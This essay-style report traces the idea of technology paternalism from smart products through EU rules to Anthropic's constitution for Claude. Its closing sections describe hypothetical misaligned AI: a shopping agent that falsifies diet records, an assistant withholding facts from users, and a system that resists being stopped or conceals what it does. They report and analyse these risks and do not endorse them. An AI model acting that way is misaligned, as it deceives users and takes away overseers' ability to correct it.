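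In the first, 271 people saw a smart speaker, watch or vacuum cleaner and said how willing they would be to use it. The more patronised they felt, the less willing they were. People who saw a product as more autonomous were more willing to use it (an estimated direct effect of 0.427), but they also felt more patronised, which was associated with less willingness (an indirect effect of −0.408), so the two effects almost cancelled out. Seeing a product as more human also had opposing effects, but the positive one was clearly larger.

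The second survey asked 311 people whether they would refuse to use a robot vacuum cleaner already on the market. Rochi distinguishes such resistance from a lack of interest. People who felt patronised were more resistant. This time, the cleaner's perceived autonomy did not significantly predict feeling patronised once the analysis controlled for how human the cleaner seemed. People who saw the cleaner as more autonomous also tended to be less resistant, the opposite of what Rochi had expected. The vacuum cleaner group in the first survey had shown no clear link between autonomy and paternalism either. Perhaps people want a vacuum cleaner to work on its own but would be less comfortable with a watch that did so.

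For the third survey, Rochi invented a cleaning machine and randomly varied its description among 450 people. In the paternalistic version, the machine made decisions without informing its owner, had preset functions that the owner could change only slightly, and gave daily tips on household cleanliness. Rochi also varied how human the machine seemed. For some participants it was "JESSI", which had something like eyes, and for others it was a plainer machine called "IES23i". The paternalistic description raised the average paternalism score from 2.22 to 3.49, a large effect. As before, participants who felt more patronised were less willing to use the machine and more inclined to refuse it.

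Rochi assigned the descriptions at random, so this is good evidence that design can make people feel patronised. The evidence that this feeling then makes them reluctant to use the cleaner is weaker, because he could not assign the feeling itself. The description had no significant direct effect on willingness to use the cleaner, and it directly reduced resistance only very slightly. People may have disliked the lack of control but appreciated a machine that needed no supervision.

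In exploratory analyses, Rochi found that feeling patronised mattered less to people who had experience with such products or took a strong interest in them. These people may have got used to being overruled, or the people who mind it most may never have bought a robot vacuum cleaner.

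## 2024 to 2026: from smart objects to AI systems

Campaigners took the term to a wider public while marketing researchers were measuring how patronised people felt by vacuum cleaners. The BigBrotherAwards are negative prizes that usually go to companies, organisations or politicians for violating privacy and data protection. In 2024 the German organisers gave one to a trend, technology paternalism. Rena Tangens delivered the award speech, *Technology Paternalism* (2024), for Digitalcourage, which had exposed Metro's loyalty cards when it was called FoeBuD.

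Tangens described three types. The intrusive type includes the doors of the ICE 4, a German high-speed train, which beep while they are open and sound an alarm of over 70 decibels before they close. Tangens traced the noise to an EU regulation meant to help visually impaired passengers, but a representative of a Swiss organisation for the blind complained that so much beeping disorients them. A spokesman for a passengers' association suspected that the railway and the manufacturer had misread the regulation, which requires only a signal 5 decibels above the surrounding noise. If he is right, none of the patrons (the people who set a machine's rules) wanted an alarm this loud.

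Her example of the pedantic type is the video assistant in football, which measures offside to the centimetre. The example fits the concept poorly because the offside rule does not exist for the offending player's own good and the referee still makes the final decision.

Tangens considered the convenient type the most dangerous, because people don't feel patronised by it and so don't resist. In February 2024 Deutsche Telekom and the start-up Brain.ai had presented a prototype smartphone without apps. Its owner would ask for a flight to Barcelona, a hotel and a good restaurant, and an AI program would arrange them. Tangens asked whether a restaurant would count as good because of favourable reviews, which someone may have bought, or because of a payment to the AI provider. She also feared that people would lose skills they no longer practised, just as drivers who always follow satellite navigation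 never learn to read a map. The less people saw for themselves, she feared, the easier they would be to manipulate.

The phone does not meet the 2005 definition of technology paternalism, because its owner could presumably reject the restaurant. *Design for Human Autonomy*, a white paper from Delft University of Technology (van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke et al., 2025), distinguishes three senses of autonomy: the capacity to make intentional decisions, freedom from outside interference, and responsibility, which includes being able to give reasons for one's choices. The phone doesn't interfere with its owners, but those who don't know how the program chose the restaurant cannot say why they are eating there, so they lose autonomy in the third sense. An override does little for them, because they have no particular reason to use it. Tangens therefore asked for different remedies, such as breaking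 up monopolies.

She may have underestimated how much people notice. *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control*, a study in *Psychology & Marketing*, compared automated shopping with automated driving. A sense of lost autonomy mattered more in shopping, which people find meaningful in itself, and a sense of lost control mattered more in driving. But a questionnaire draws attention to losses that someone using a convenient phone might overlook.

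### Kolpondinos on digital identity and AI agents

Martina Kolpondinos worked for 15 months on the Swiss government's electronic identity team. In *Technology Paternalism Expands*, an article of 16 March 2026, she used the term to argue for "self-sovereign identity", in which people hold their own digital credentials instead of depending on a platform. Christopher Allen, who chose that name for the idea in 2016, recommended her article as a diagnosis of what had gone wrong with digital identity. His notes, Garden Patch's *Technology Paternalism Masks Coercion*, set out her four forms of technology paternalism:

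- **Design:** defaults, layout and wording steer people, as when a prominent "quick setup" button draws them away from the advanced settings.
- **Algorithmic:** recommender systems rank and filter what people see before they have looked at anything.
- **Infrastructural:** credentials, reputation and contacts build up in one company's system until leaving it costs too much.
- **Protective:** designers justify restrictions as safety measures, so anyone who questions them risks looking irresponsible.

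Only the protective form clearly involves a claim to act for people's own good, and only some protective restrictions are impossible to overrule. A default that the user can change resembles Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria. Lock-in is a serious problem, but a company can lock customers in without pretending to help them. Allen goes further and calls all four forms coercion, which seems too strong a word for a prominent button.

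Kolpondinos extended the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. She wrote that when agents use identity-verification systems, "automated decisions multiply without traceable human accountability" (quoted in Garden Patch's *Kolpondinos (2026) Technology Paternalism*). For example, if a bank's agent wrongly rejects someone's identity document and an insurer's agent relies on that rejection, the customer is refused twice, and perhaps no employee knows the reason for either refusal. Kolpondinos added that such mistakes do the most harm to the people least able to contest them. She also cited a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata Identity in which 84% of organisations doubted that they could pass a compliance audit of their agents' behaviour. Strata Identity sells identity software, so it has an interest in such doubts.

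Her four countermeasures expand the right to the last word. People should be able to *override* a decision, *contest* it through a defined process, *inspect* the reasoning behind it and *exit* the system without losing what they have built up. Inspection addresses a weakness of the 2005 remedy, which is that an off switch is useless to someone who does not know what the machine has decided. Contesting helps where an override would be unreasonable. The bank cannot let every customer overrule an identity check, because impostors would do so too, but it can let customers challenge the result with a human reviewer.

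In the notes, Allen turns the list into a strict test, counting any system that fails even one of the four points as technology paternalism. An electronic passport gate would fail because travellers cannot override it, although it exists mainly to protect other people. The list is more useful as a guide to what might be missing than as a definition.

### Spiekermann's own statements on AI

Spiekermann had applied the idea to AI before either of them. In a 2019 Deutsche Telekom interview, *Man must always have the last word*, she said her greatest fear was that people would come to think AI was intelligent enough to patronise them. She set a "hard limit": AI must not make decisions about people. This is stricter than the 2005 paper, which accepted automatic decisions as long as people could generally overrule them. It also leaves open which person should have the last word. When a bank's software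 refuses a loan, for example, that person could be a clerk who confirms the refusal rather than the applicant.

Spiekermann returned to cars in an interview with Schlaffer (2025), *KI fehlt beides* ("AI lacks both", meaning wisdom and courage). She complained that modern cars constantly tell her what to do, supposedly for safety, and that many of the functions can no longer be switched off. She called this technology paternalism. When asked whether more safety wasn't a good thing, she dismissed the question as a way of shutting down debate and replied that people get angry when something takes away their freedom. Their anger may be a good reason for a carmaker to reconsider a feature, but it does not settle whether the feature is justified, because angry drivers can still endanger pedestrians.

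Spiekermann describes her most detailed alternative in a March 2026 article in FIfF-Kommunikation, the magazine of the computer scientists' association FIfF. She imagines a car like KITT, the talking car in the television series *Knight Rider*. The driver, not the manufacturer, fully controls the car, and it protects her without patronising her or letting anyone monitor her centrally. Spiekermann also suggests an AI agent that decides who may contact its user, when and where, provided that the user configures and controls it. The agent would act automatically all day, but the user would still have the final say.

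But a car that obeys only its driver would also obey a drunk one. The harm-to-others rule of 2005 dealt with this problem, which the picture of KITT leaves out. Spiekermann considers other people elsewhere in the article. She presents ten rules for the digital world that 16 scholars and writers modelled on the Ten Commandments in 2025. The ninth forbids using machines to undermine the freedom of others, and she applies it to employers who monitor staff working from home. She writes that these employers should not be surprised when employees buy a "mouse jiggler", a gadget that makes an absent worker appear to be at the computer. The road workers Kinder and colleagues studied found similar ways round their devices.

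### Speed assistance in European cars

Apart from Spiekermann's remark about cars, none of these authors measures current rules against the right to the last word. The following comparison with three such rules is therefore this report's own.

Drivers come closest to having the right under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which requires cars to have intelligent speed assistance. This system gets the speed limit from road signs, roadside signals or digital maps and alerts a driver who exceeds it. It has been compulsory in all new cars in the EU since 7 July 2024, according to GB News' *Driving law changes introducing EU speed limiters to all new cars*. The driver must be able to switch it off, and it must not stop the driver from going faster. Some versions cut engine power at the limit, but the driver can override them by pressing the accelerator further,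 according to the European Transport Safety Council's notice *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*.

The system comes back on every time the driver starts the car. One critic, quoted in Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently*, called it a sign that cars will increasingly decide what people can do. Jack Cousens of the AA, a British motoring organisation, answered that the system only beeps and flashes and that the driver keeps control. Cousens is right about the present rule, because drivers can switch the system off on every journey, but a driver who has to do so each morning may well feel nagged.

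European lawmakers have left drivers more freedom here than the harm-to-others rule demands, since the rule would permit even a limiter that nobody could override. They were similarly cautious about alcohol locks, requiring only that new cars have a standard interface for fitting one later.

Spiekermann's complaint about functions that cannot be switched off is thus wrong for speed assistance, and also for emergency braking and lane keeping, which drivers can override or switch off one at a time. It is right about the event data recorder, which stores a car's speed and braking around a crash and which nobody may deactivate. But the recorder doesn't overrule the driver, and the regulation forbids it to store anything that identifies the car or its owner. These rules could change, because the EU's vehicle standards are due for review in 2027 (ETSC, 2026).

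### Human overseers under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. It gives the power to override such a system to human overseers appointed by the organisation using it, rather than to the people the software turns down. The maker must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, watch for the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

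There is a good reason for this, since applicants who could overrule a refusal would grant themselves the loan. The right to the last word works best for decisions that mainly affect the person exercising it, such as what to order from the supermarket, and less well when two parties have a stake in the result. The short definition of 2005 doesn't help the applicant either, because it refers to "object owners" and the bank owns the software.

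Another article of the AI Act entitles applicants to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, and European data-protection law generally lets them contest a fully automated decision and ask for human intervention. In Kolpondinos's terms, they can inspect and contest, but only the overseer can override. How well this protects applicants depends on how much attention the overseer pays. A clerk who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may rarely reverse one, despite having full legal power to do so.

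Article 14 does not yet bind most of these systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment. The obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

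### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

The third rule comes from the constitution that the company Anthropic published on 22 January 2026 and uses to train its Claude AI models. It is close to Spiekermann and Pallas on legal activities that endanger only the person asking for help. Claude is to weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy and should generally lean towards autonomy. The person who drills without safety glasses would probably get advice on drilling, perhaps with a warning. But this is a presumption that can be outweighed, and users have no switch to enforce it. If Claude refuses, they can argue with it or use another product.

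Users' ability to argue with the system is new. A language model can take an unusual circumstance into account, as the nurse who hid the cigarettes could and a coded rule cannot. It may also judge wrongly or inconsistently, and a persuasive liar can exploit its flexibility. For especially dangerous cases, Anthropic keeps a few firm rules that no user can argue away.

The constitution is much firmer about human oversight. Claude may disagree and may decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to prevent legitimate overseers from correcting or stopping it. Anthropic gives this priority over Claude's other values for now because training is imperfect and a model may have acquired flawed values without anyone noticing. If the people instructing Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes settle the matter, so humans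 keep the final say through the company rather than the user.

### Rules that people wrote and aims that nobody chose

Anthropic's reason for oversight involves a danger that the 2005 paper did not address. The machines Spiekermann and Pallas describe carry out rules that people wrote, whereas a misaligned AI system pursues aims that it picked up in training and that nobody chose. A refrigerator that refuses to order butter because its manufacturer disapproves of butter is working as intended. A shopping agent would be misaligned if its developers trained it to improve customers' recorded diets and it learned to leave butter off the record.

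This change weakens the argument about patrons most. Nobody wrote the rule that a misaligned system follows, so there is no author to complain to, and engineers may not be able to find the rule and delete it. People still decide to train the system, release it and keep it running, and they remain accountable for those decisions. But a regulator who identifies them still has to find out how to correct the machine.

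The word "paternalism" usually doesn't fit either, since a misaligned system need not be acting for anyone's good, or even claim to be. But a system can be both misaligned and paternalistic. For example, developers might train an assistant to be considerate and end up with one that withholds upsetting facts from users for their own good, which the developers never wanted.

The demand for an override still applies, but it is harder to meet. In 2005 the question was whether designers would provide a switch, and everyone could assume that it would work. A capable system with an aim of its own may have a reason to avoid being stopped, because stopping would keep it from achieving that aim. Its makers therefore have to ensure that it accepts correction, as well as give people the means to correct it. The conflict between calm and control also remains and is sharper, since a misaligned system might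 conceal what it is doing, whereas a smart refrigerator only acts without notifying its user.

Spiekermann does not take this step. In *… dann sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), an interview with the Austrian magazine profil, she rejected warnings about a superintelligence escaping human control. She said that none of the people issuing them had explained what in their data pointed to it, and that hardly any of her colleagues believed dead matter could come alive and become conscious. She thought such talk distracted the public from real problems, such as faulty software and students who let AI do their thinking. Her demand for evidence is reasonable, but the risk does not depend on consciousness. A chess program pursues checkmate without being conscious, and an agent could pursue the wrong aim in the same way.

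The remedies for misalignment and paternalism can also conflict. Developers want to guard against misalignment by keeping the power to correct their systems and stopping users from removing safeguards, but guarding against paternalism requires protecting users from the developers. The harm-to-others rule suggests that developers may keep control over safeguards that protect other people but should leave users the choices that endanger only themselves. However, developers usually decide which safeguards are which, and they can describe both kinds as "safety".
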